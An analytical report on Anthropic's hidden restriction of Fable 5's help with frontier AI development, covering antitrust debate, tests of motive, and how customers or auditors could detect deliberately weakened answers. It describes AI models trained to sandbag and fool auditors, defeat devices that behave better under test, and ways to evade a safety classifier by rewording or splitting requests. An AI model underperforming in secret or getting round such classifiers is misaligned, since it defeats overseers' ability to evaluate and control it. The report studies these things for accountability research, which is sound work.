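The request met opposition in Washington. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and antitrust exemptions. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

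Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies' request for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. It reports that the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

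Antitrust experts were also sceptical, though more open to official guidance. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected the views of specialists the Chamber had chosen. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought any explicit coordination would require an exemption or guidance. A third preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep the public safe.

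Companies can already ask for such guidance. The Justice Department issues *business review letters*, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. There is also a precedent for general guidance on security from 2014, when the two agencies announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

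These routes offer less certainty than an exemption. A business review letter does not bind courts or prevent customers from suing, and companies may hesitate to describe their plans to an agency whose chairman is suspicious of them. Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect companies either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and accepted their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity.

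A US waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where an agreement between American developers can break EU law if it affects the European market. The European Commission can give companies informal guidance on new legal questions, so Constantin's claim that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a similar waiver is slightly too strong. But the guidance would not bind national courts, so a developer could follow it and still face a claim from European customers.

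## How could regulators and users tell which motive governs a restriction?

A company that restricts AI help with AI research usually has more than one reason, and all of them can be sincere. If its safety researchers, lawyers and sales staff approve the same restriction, the question of what the company "really" intended has no clear answer.

Anthropic itself links the two motives. In its February risk report, it wrote that losing its place at the frontier would mean losing a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to benefit the public, though it also wrote that there were limits to what it would do to keep that place. Someone who believes this can want to hold rivals back for the sake of both the company and the public. So even if an employee wrote "this protects our lead" in an internal memo about a restriction, that would not prove that safety was a pretext.

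It is more useful to ask whether the restriction would look the same if it brought the developer no commercial benefit, or if it did nothing for safety. American courts ask a similar question when an employer has mixed motives. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board refused to rehire a teacher who had made obscene gestures at students and had also, lawfully, told a radio station about a dress code. The Supreme Court let the board defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision even if the teacher had not called the station.

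If a company would keep a restriction unchanged without its commercial benefit but not without its safety benefit, safety governs the restriction. The reverse points to commerce. If the company would keep the restriction unchanged with either benefit alone, each motive was enough by itself.

How a developer treats two kinds of customer best reveals its motive. A developer protecting its sales would worry more about a careful competitor, while one focused on safety would worry more about a reckless laboratory that sells nothing. Either motive would lead a developer to refuse a reckless competitor, so that refusal is poor evidence of motive. The seven tests below check details that would differ depending on the motive.

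### The developer's own use

A developer that thinks faster AI research is dangerous has reason to slow its own research too, especially if it is in the lead. Anthropic did not do so in June. Before releasing Fable 5, it had used Mythos 5 extensively in its daily research. Its trial waiting period for new models came almost six months later.

A developer that fails this test may still be sincere, because it may believe its own staff work under better safeguards, just as hospitals lock up dangerous drugs but let pharmacists handle them. The developer may also fear pausing alone, as Anthropic does. A company could also pass the test easily by limiting internal work it no longer needed.

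Even a restriction with a strong safety case can miss some of a company's internal use. Anthropic acknowledged in its February report that its automated screening for bioweapons work covered internal traffic "heavily but not universally".

### Danger or competition

A safety rule should depend on how dangerous a request is, regardless of who makes it, while a competing-use clause depends on whether the user is a competitor. Anthropic's biology limit works like a safety rule, since it blocks even a virologist at a public hospital who will never compete with Anthropic.

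The limit on frontier development has features of both a safety policy and protection from competitors, because its classifier sorts requests by subject while Anthropic's developer documentation refers to "competing AI models". The June 2026 version already used that phrase, so the commercial wording was not added later.

This test can mislead because almost any company able to train a dangerous frontier model will also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards to each model's capability, but this does little to distinguish the motives, because the assistance that adds the most danger is also what a rival would value most.

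### Access for a careful rival

The clearest of the seven tests is whether Anthropic would refuse to help a rival developer that could prove its safeguards were as good as Anthropic's. A company worried only about carelessness would have no reason to refuse, but one worried about competition would have a strong reason.

Anthropic has announced no access programme for frontier development, though Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists routes for life sciences researchers and security teams.

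The limit may not have applied to some customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 does not include Fable's classifiers. If a vetted partner received Mythos 5 to defend critical software and also trained frontier models, it would have had the help that Anthropic withheld from the public, though Anthropic's terms could still have forbidden that use. Anthropic said the later Mythos 5.1 relaxes "certain" safeguards and named biology and cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether the frontier limit applies to that model.

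Anthropic may lack a scheme for approving rivals simply because checking them is hard. A biology laboratory can show its licences and that it has a biosafety committee, but AI developers have no agreed standard for equal safeguards, and a rival would have to reveal its security arrangements to a competitor. A developer could also offer a scheme whose conditions nobody can meet.

A company could also refuse to help even a careful rival for safety reasons, because the rival's research adds to the overall pace of AI development. Anthropic gives this reason in the Fable 5 system card, alongside its worry about weaker safeguards. But the argument applies at least as strongly to the leading developer's own research. A company that restricts careful rivals but not itself therefore needs a further reason, such as that it can verify only its own safeguards.

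### Published risk findings

Anthropic published experiments that support its biology limit. In one, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed protection for crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists, which suggested that Mythos 5 could substitute for rare expertise. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere.

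The findings behind the frontier limit were weaker. In June, Anthropic wrote that it was still unsure how severe the risks of accelerating AI development were. It had found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work mainly in engineering, which at least matches the subjects it restricted.

On its current help page, Anthropic warns of cyberattacks and bioweapons but does not explain what danger a frontier development request poses. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and distillation, but not frontier development. That omission is only weak evidence against a safety motive, because the report presents notable cases of misuse rather than every risk. The restriction matched Anthropic's stated risks more closely from November, when the company said it had met its threshold for automated research.

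A developer writes both the findings and the thresholds, so it can influence how well they support a restriction. The Next Web reported that Anthropic narrowed its trigger for novel biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for automated AI research, and found the new text harder to follow but acceptable. A company sincerely concerned about safety may also impose a restriction before it has strong evidence, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

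### Who bears the cost

A restriction that loses money the developer cannot recover is hard to explain commercially. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and it still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. Customers in those fields have money to spend, and turning them away does little to protect Anthropic from other AI developers. But the broad filter also let Anthropic start selling Fable 5 for everything else weeks or months sooner.

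The frontier limit probably costs Anthropic much less, because the company designed it to affect very little traffic. Anthropic also passes part of the cost to its customers, who pay for a request that the frontier or biology classifier blocks before Fable writes anything, and pay again if an Opus model then answers. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of code would cost $1 before any second charge. Anthropic says it charges for these requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point.

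The cost of a restriction to the company that imposes it can also be a misleading sign of motive. A company that uses a restriction to raise its rivals' costs loses sales at first, and a sincere safety measure may cost little.

### Academics and non-profit researchers

Lambert criticised Anthropic for not exempting academics. Such an exemption would seem to show good faith, but its absence may not indicate a competitive motive, because the biology limit has no general exemption either. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists who receive the company's support can still use only Opus models. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a separate life sciences programme that it is setting up with the US government.

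A dangerous pathogen is just as dangerous in a university laboratory, so a safety rule may have to cover academics. A purely commercial rule might exempt them, since most do not compete with the developer and an exemption would earn goodwill. A blanket exemption is therefore weak evidence of a safety motive. A better test is whether a university group that lacks the computing power to train a frontier model can get the help. Such a group poses little direct danger or competition, so refusing it suggests either that the filter is crude or that the developer fears rivals will read what the group publishes.

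### Disclosure and expiry

Disclosure shows whether a developer is honest about a restriction, but not why it imposed one. Companies openly publish competing-use clauses, which are commercial, while a developer with a real safety concern may have good reason to keep some details of a filter from attackers.

Disclosure helps outsiders notice when a restriction grows. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that users had helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers by reporting false positives. Users could not report false positives from a hidden limit, and Anthropic could have widened the restricted category without anyone clearly noticing.

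Regulators and users could learn more about the motive if the developer published a condition for ending the restriction. A developer worried about weak safeguards could promise to lift the limit for companies that pass an independent inspection, while one worried about its lead would rather keep the limit as long as the lead lasts. A promise to end the restriction once rivals sell equally good help would fit both motives, because by then the restriction would prevent little danger and protect little profit.

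### Three restrictions compared

The table applies the tests to Fable's two limits and to a competing-use clause that no classifier enforces, with Anthropic's terms as the example.

| Test | Limit on frontier development | Biology limit | Competing-use clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer limit its own comparable use? | Not in June; a trial 14-day wait for new models began by late November | Partly; in February, screening missed some internal traffic | No |
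| Does the rule follow danger or competitor status? | Both: the classifier goes by subject, but the documentation refers to competing models | Danger | Competitor status |
| Could a rival with equal safeguards qualify? | No published route; private exemptions unknown | Vetted life sciences users can apply; whether a rival developer could qualify is unknown | Only if Anthropic approves; criteria unknown |
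| Does it match published risk findings? | Weakly in June, better since November | Closely | Anthropic cites none in the clause |
| Does the developer bear a cost? | Probably little; current amount unknown | Probably substantial; amount unknown | Unknown |
| Are academics exempt? | No published exemption | No general exemption, but an access programme has begun | No general exemption |
| Is it disclosed, and can it lapse? | Disclosed, and visible to users since June; no published end condition | Disclosed and loosened once; no end date | Disclosed; no published end condition |

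Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the biology limit, as safety is for the clause, but either motive could partly explain the frontier limit. A company with nothing to gain commercially might still have restricted this help in June, since Anthropic had published its worry about other developers four months earlier. But such a company would probably have defined the restricted category by danger and given careful rivals some way to apply for access. A company with no safety concern could have imposed almost the same limit just to enforce its terms.

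These seven answers should not be given equal weight. Suppose an investigator initially thinks safety and commerce are equally likely to govern a restriction, then learns that it gives careful rivals no way to qualify. If the same is true of 60% of safety-led restrictions and 90% of commercial ones (both numbers are invented), the probability that safety governs falls from 50% to 40%, since 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. Learning that academics have no exemption would then change the estimate little, because the lack of any vetting programme could explain both facts.

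### What a regulator could demand

Users can fill in much of the table from published pages, but filling in most of the unknowns requires documents that only the developer has. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents during an investigation. It can also order them to answer questions for a study, as it did in January 2024, when it asked Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies about AI investments and partnerships.

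Internal risk memos would show what Anthropic knew and when. A memo written before the decision that compared the danger of different kinds of help would support the safety explanation. An estimate of how many months the limit would delay particular rivals could fit either motive, so a regulator would want to know whether staff went on to discuss sales or the risks of an early release. If engineers had proposed access for careful rivals, the reason for rejecting that design would be some of the best evidence available.

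A regulator could also ask for the classifier's specification. Anthropic's biology classifier has a "constitution", a set of rules that separate restricted from permitted content. Anthropic rewrote those rules with advice from internal and external experts, then used them to produce new training data. If the frontier classifier has a similar document, the regulator could check it for references to dangerous capabilities or competing products, and see which "non-standard chips" it covers. The regulator could also examine the *safety margin*, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution, and ask for an explanation if that margin is wide around work that mainly matters to competitors.

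If a company's exemption list included a large customer while a careful small laboratory could not get an exemption, safety would be a poor explanation for the restriction. The company's correspondence could show whether sales staff offered to lift the restriction in return for a bigger contract, or whether anyone described it to investors as protection from competitors.

Anthropic has an unusual set of records from its interviews with Claude models about the original hidden safeguards. The internal documents it gave the models would show how the company explained the restriction privately, and the transcripts would show which objections Mythos 5 raised.

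None of these records would be conclusive alone. Employees who expect an investigation choose their words carefully, and a salesperson's boast does not prove why executives approved a policy. Companies can also usually withhold confidential legal advice.

### What outside reviewers can settle

An independent reviewer can examine evidence the public cannot see and report whether it makes up for a weak public argument. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR saw five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR still concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

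Outside review can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. It also described how the two versions differed, so readers can separate METR's first judgement from its response to those changes.

But the evaluators were asking whether the risk was low, not why Anthropic restricted its customers. Even with complete access to the risk evidence, they could establish only that a danger was real. A company can cite a real danger while acting mainly to protect its profits, so someone would also have to read the rejected proposals and the sales correspondence to identify the motive.

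Anthropic has given different reasons for withholding information. In the Fable 5 system card, it wrote that it was hard to be fully open about its internal measures of acceleration "for competitive reasons", and it removed a passage from its February report to protect intellectual property. It justified the redactions in METR's November assessment by citing the danger of accelerating other developers. Withholding the same kind of figure can therefore serve either safety or commercial interests.

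A voluntary reviewer also depends on the company for access, and Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The trust had not used this power when The Next Web wrote about it.

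## Can users detect a restriction that is hidden from them?

A customer can almost never tell from a single answer that a developer has deliberately weakened it. Someone who suspects a restriction on a particular subject can test for it with hundreds of tasks, but also needs a trustworthy baseline to compare the results with. Ordinary customers usually don't have one when a developer weakens its own model.

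### Why a weakened answer looks ordinary

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. They also fail at hard tasks even without a restriction. Under the hidden methods that Anthropic named for Fable 5 in June 2026, the same model would have kept answering under the same name, and no refusal would have revealed the limit.

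Suppose Fable normally fails 30% of an engineer's tasks, and a hidden limit raises that to 40% for the requests it affects. Suppose also that it affects 30% of the engineer's requests, about the share that Anthropic's June figures imply for the affected organisations. When an answer fails, the probability that the limit was responsible for weakening it is

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 36%

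The engineer would have put the probability at 30% before reading the answer, so the failure reveals very little.

Anthropic has had trouble detecting even accidental damage to its own models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025 and affected 16% of them in its worst hour. Users complained, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. Its evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company began investigating only in late August.

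A second case involved a change to the model's instructions, which resembles one of the hidden methods. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that in April 2026 the company told Claude to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but scores on one test in a later, broader set fell by 3%. Anthropic wrote in the post, "We never intentionally degrade our models", and less than two months later it announced the hidden limit on Fable 5.

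### How many tests it would take

If Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic means 0.03% of requests, a tester who sends *n* random requests has a 1 − 0.9997ⁿ chance of encountering the hidden limit at least once. That chance reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. On average, three of those 10,000 answers would be weaker, and the tester would not know which ones.

Users could not realistically detect the restriction by comparing average quality. If it cut the success rate from 70% to 60% on 0.03% of requests, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.003 percentage points. Detecting that would take more than three billion runs on each side of the comparison.

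A tester can do much better by choosing tasks from the suspected category, such as repairing distributed training code. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed on each side is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (its *significance level*). Telling 60% from 70% takes about 350 runs on each side. The required number of runs grows quickly if the classifier misses some of the test tasks, because unaffected answers shrink the measured difference.

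| Share of test tasks the limit affects | Success rate without the limit | Measured success rate with it | Runs on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 60% | About 350 |
| Half | 70% | 65% | About 1,400 |
| One in ten | 70% | 69% | About 33,000 |

At an illustrative $2 per run, the test would cost about $1,400 in the first case and more than $130,000 in the last. A severe limit would be much easier to detect, since a drop from 70% to 20% would show up in about a dozen runs on each side.

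### What to compare the answers with

The best comparison is with an unrestricted version of the same model. For Fable 5, that was Mythos 5, which Anthropic built from the same weights. If Fable did worse than Mythos on the same tasks with the same settings, its safeguards would be the likely cause, but ordinary customers could not use Mythos to check.

A customer could instead compare two ways of buying the same model, for example directly from Anthropic and through a cloud company. This works only if the limit applies to just one of them. A difference could also have an innocent cause. The 2025 routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak but no more than 0.18% of those on Amazon Bedrock, and nobody had intended the difference.

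The remaining option is to use matched tasks outside the restricted category. A tester might compare repairs to distributed training code with equally difficult repairs to a distributed database. Fable might be worse at training code even without a restriction, so the tester would also need to run both sets of tasks on another company's model. If that model succeeded on 70% of both sets, and Fable on 60% of the training tasks and 70% of the database tasks, detecting the difference would take about 680 runs of each model on each set, or about 2,700 in total. Even then, the difference could mean that Anthropic had trained Fable less on that subject.

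Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about whether a determined rival could detect the hidden limit. One expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern in a few hours. Another doubted that a company could easily recognise weakened AI research if it had never seen Mythos do the same work at full strength. The second commenter has the better argument unless the limit is severe, because a company that does more runs still has no full-strength results to compare them with.

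### What auditing research can detect

Most research on auditing AI services looks for resellers that charge for one model and secretly supply a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early statistical test for this. They collected answers to the same 25 prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. Their measure of distance is

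average matches within group 1 + average matches within group 2 − 2 × average matches between the groups

If both groups of answers come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compressing or watermarking the model. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and each audit cost less than $1.

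Gao and colleagues could use Meta's published weights as the trusted copy. For closed models, auditors have used the developer's official service instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the equality test to unofficial resellers in this way, but warned that passing it does not certify a faithful service. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models tend to give different answers. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. Neither method would help if the developer had weakened the official service, because the weakened model would then be the trusted copy.

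Partial substitution is harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues mixed answers from a full model with answers from a compressed copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the equality test did no better than chance. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for harmless differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 cases tested.

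However, the test in *API-TAIL* almost completely missed one substitute closely related to the advertised model, the previous version of Qwen served by Qwen's own developer. Under ordinary user settings, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. Answers under a hidden limit on Fable would be an even closer match, because they would come from Fable itself. The lowest substitution rate in the experiments was 5%, more than 160 times Anthropic's 0.03%.

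Other researchers compare a service's current behavior with its earlier behavior. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. In laboratory tests, their method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method they tried had difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation. Only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace supplied the necessary probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoided the need for these probabilities by finding prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token, so that a small change in the model can alter the answer.

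This kind of monitoring works well when a company changes the whole model, but a limit that applies only to certain subjects would leave the answer to "x" unchanged. Fable 5 also had its limit from the day of release, so customers had no unrestricted period to use for comparison.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a way to test a service without any outside reference. Customers can often pay for a model to reason longer before it answers. The researchers sent each problem twice in random order, once at the paid level of effort and once at a lower level. If a reseller secretly reduced the paid level to the lower one, each answer would be equally likely to be better, apart from ties. The paid level would then win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time, so as few as 14 requests can certify the service. The researchers could certify 20 of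 27 models, and six of seven commercial resellers failed at least one audit.

Their test depends on a setting that the customer can change, and Anthropic gave customers no way to turn the hidden limit on or off. If the limit weakened both answers, the one with more reasoning could still be better, and the service would pass the test.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for suspicious patterns of mistakes, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. They first used up to 192 models to estimate each question's difficulty. The method caught at least 80% of the models they had instructed to behave differently on selected questions, with a 10% false-alarm rate. But those models had instructions to be extremely cautious on a safety test. A limit that made Fable slightly worse at every question about training infrastructure might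 produce a pattern of mistakes that looks normal.

Auditors can miss deliberate underperformance even with far more access than customers have. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team audited five models, two of which another team had trained to underperform on some tests. The auditors had the weights and 160 person-hours, but classified only one model correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperforming models and had been trained to imitate a weaker model's mistakes.

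With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly. Later analysis confirmed that training on a single correct example restored the full ability of both underperforming models, but this training also improved some honest models. The audit was one contest against a team trying to fool the auditors, so it does not give a general failure rate. It does show that access to a model's weights is not enough to make hidden underperformance obvious. In Fable's case, examining the weights alone might not reveal the limit, because Anthropic could apply it through separate software.

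| Method | What an ordinary Claude customer lacks |
|---|---|
| Equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | A trusted, unrestricted copy of the model |
| Unusual answers (*API-TAIL*) | Claude's weights |
| Knowledge questions (*KBF*) | An official service known to be unrestricted |
| Tracking probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Token probabilities, which Anthropic did not offer in March 2025, and an unrestricted period |
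| Comparing effort levels (Zhang and colleagues) | A setting that turns the limit off |
| Patterns of mistakes (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) | Questions on the restricted subject that many models have already answered |
| Training on correct examples (Taylor and colleagues) | Permission and tools to train Claude freely |

### Damage to outside evaluations

Hidden degradation makes published test results hard to interpret, because a score may mix full-strength answers with answers the developer has weakened. Even visible fallbacks complicated testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that safeguards interfered with about 35% of the tasks in one test, Agents' Last Exam. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over. The evaluators could report the two groups separately because the software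 had logged each switch.

Vals AI, another evaluator, could also publish two scores for a test of graduate-level science. Fable and its fallback together scored 93.18%, but counting refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56%. If a limit were hidden, an evaluator would get only one score and could not tell how much the limit had lowered it.

A hidden restriction could make a dangerous model look safe, because most outside evaluators could use only the public version. Suppose an evaluator considers a model dangerous if it completes at least 50% of a set of AI research tasks. The unrestricted model completes 55%, but a hidden limit lowers the public version's score to 45%. The evaluator would conclude that the model was below the threshold, while the developer's staff could be using the version above it.

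*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares misleading behaviour in AI tests to the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. That software recognised laboratory conditions and made the engine run more cleanly. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Ferrara defines a defeat device as something that detects a test, secretly changes the system's behaviour and produces a better result in the test than in normal use. A safety filter that openly refuses a request does not qualify.

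The hidden limit on Fable fits this definition only partly. It responded to the subject of a request, not to signs of a test, and Anthropic had disclosed the general policy. But the limit could have had a similar effect on a customer who chose Fable for its scores on ordinary programming and then used it to build training infrastructure.

### Records that would make detection unnecessary

A developer could attach a digitally signed record to each answer. The record would list the exact model, the reasoning effort, any change to the prompt and any steering or extra weights, because the model's name alone would not reveal a weakened Fable. The signature would let the customer check that the record came from the developer and that no reseller had altered it.

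A false signed record would give customers and regulators evidence of deception, but a signature does not prove that the record is true. Special hardware could provide stronger proof. Cai and colleagues describe chips with a protected area that can certify which software and weights are running there. In their test of a small Llama model handling 64 requests at once, this protection reduced total output by less than 3% and made users wait about 16% longer for the first token. The certificate would have to cover every program that can change a request or an answer, including the classifier, and customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

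Mathematical proofs could reduce the need for that trust, but they are still too slow for ordinary use. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. A faster alternative, TOPLOC, still requires the developer's cooperation.

An independent auditor with access to the unrestricted model could avoid most of the statistical difficulty. If the developer also supplied its record of flagged requests, the auditor could run a few hundred of them with and without the restriction, instead of searching through millions of ordinary requests. Customers might object to outsiders reading their work, so the auditor may need to get their consent or use its own test tasks. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognise an audit and give the auditor better answers, so the auditor should also send some tasks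 through ordinary accounts.

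## What would an honest restriction require, and whom would it still hurt?

An honest restriction works as the developer describes and exists for the reason the developer gives, and outsiders can check both. The developer may still profit from it. Most of these requirements take little effort to meet, but telling users when the restriction takes effect can make it easier to evade.

### Hidden and narrow, or visible and broad

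Anthropic justified hiding the first Fable 5 limit by saying that a hidden filter can be narrower than a visible one (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

The argument works because a notice gives an evader feedback. Someone whose request for help with a training cluster triggers a fallback can rename the variables, describe the cluster as a weather simulation or split the task in two, and keep trying until the notice stops appearing. To prevent this, the developer has to block harmless requests that resemble the barred ones, so that a small change of wording isn't enough. If evaders never learn which attempts failed, the developer can block far fewer harmless requests.

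A hidden limit may affect fewer innocent requests than a visible one, but it also makes people doubt good answers. Suppose that among a million requests, a visible filter wrongly flags 1,000 and a hidden one only 200. If each visible mistake wastes five minutes of a user's time, the extra 800 mistakes waste about 67 hours. Now suppose 10,000 of the million requests concern machine learning, and the hidden limit makes those users spend one more minute checking each answer, which adds up to about 167 hours. With these invented numbers, the hidden limit wastes more time if users spend over 24 extra seconds checking each answer, even before counting the 200 people who act on worse answers.

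Lambert thinks safety will suffer too, because people without clear information about how an AI system behaves will not develop safe ways of working with it.

Secrecy is also harder to justify for AI research than for biology. One answer about a pathogen might do irreversible harm, so a biology filter has to stop almost every attempt. Building a frontier model takes thousands of requests over many months, and a filter that misses some of them can still slow the project. But a rival that found a reliable way to disguise its requests could use it repeatedly, so the developer would have to keep updating the filter.

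Experience since June suggests Anthropic mainly gained time by hiding the limit. By September the visible filter had one of the company's lowest false positive rates, so making it visible did not force Anthropic to keep it unusually broad. But false positives trade off against evasion, and Anthropic has not published how often people evade the filter. In June, Lambert proposed waiting instead: "Don't release the model if you can't hit your safety targets."

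One middle course is for a developer to publish the restricted category and notify users every time the restriction is applied, but keep secret the signals the classifier uses and the threshold at which it acts. Anthropic does roughly this now. This secrecy hinders people who try to evade the restriction by studying the rules, but not those who learn by trial and error, so the developer also has to watch for accounts that send many versions of the same flagged request.

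Notifying users a day later would deny quick feedback to people trying to evade the restriction. But an engineer might spend that day building on a weakened answer, so a delay is acceptable only if answers aren't weakened until users are notified.

A better compromise is to hide the detection but never secretly weaken an answer. The developer would answer suspicious requests normally, have a person review accounts that send many of them, and then openly warn or restrict those accounts. A barred project might get a few days of help before the review. That would be too risky for a policy on bioweapons, but tolerable for one that aims only to delay a project lasting months. The main drawback is less privacy, because the developer's employees would read some customers' work.

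### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose customers send a million requests, of which 100 are barred. If the classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about 1,000 of its roughly 1,090 flags are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent requests | About 1,000 | About 998,900 | 999,900 |
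| All requests | About 1,090 | About 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are right, or about 8%. Innocent requests outnumber barred ones by almost 10,000 to one, so a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 90 innocent requests, an error rate of 0.009%.

The mistakes also mostly affect people whose work resembles the restricted category. If all 1,000 wrong flags came from 10,000 requests about machine learning, one in ten requests in that field would be wrongly flagged, compared with an average of one in a thousand for all innocent requests.

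Anthropic's launch tests show how much safeguards can interrupt ordinary technical work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Anthropic did not report the refusals by category, and the cybersecurity filter may have caused most of them, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of the frontier filter alone.

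A wrong flag can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic, a conversation in Claude's apps stays on Opus until the user switches back. Even after the user returns to Fable, it may fall back again because the flagged request is still in the conversation, although editing the earlier message often helps.

### The researchers it affects

Academics are likely to trigger the filter because small experiments use the same methods as large ones. A university group training a small model on 16 chips may use the same software and run into the same errors as a company with 100,000 chips. A request to fix one of those errors may not show how large the project is. Flagging this group would be a mistake, since Anthropic wants to restrict only frontier development.

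Some builders of open models work at a scale that fits the category. Flagging them is correct under Anthropic's rule, so a more accurate classifier would not help them. They need a narrower rule or an exemption.

Other researchers may stop asking the model for help. A commenter on Lambert's essay, who works on language models for genomes, said they would not "even try to talk to Fable". People who give up send no requests for the classifier to flag, so a developer that counts only false positives will underestimate the harm.

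Restrictions are a particular problem for safety researchers, who often need the same tools as people who make models more capable. To study deception, a researcher may train a model to deceive, which requires a working training pipeline. To find abilities that a model is hiding, auditors may have to train it further, as Taylor and colleagues did. Anthropic's safety team steered Mythos 5's activations to study how the model behaves when it is less aware of being graded. Anthropic had named the same technique as a possible way to weaken Fable's answers.

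Safety and commercial results also overlap. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. A classifier cannot determine from a request for help with such training which result will matter more, and the researcher may not know.

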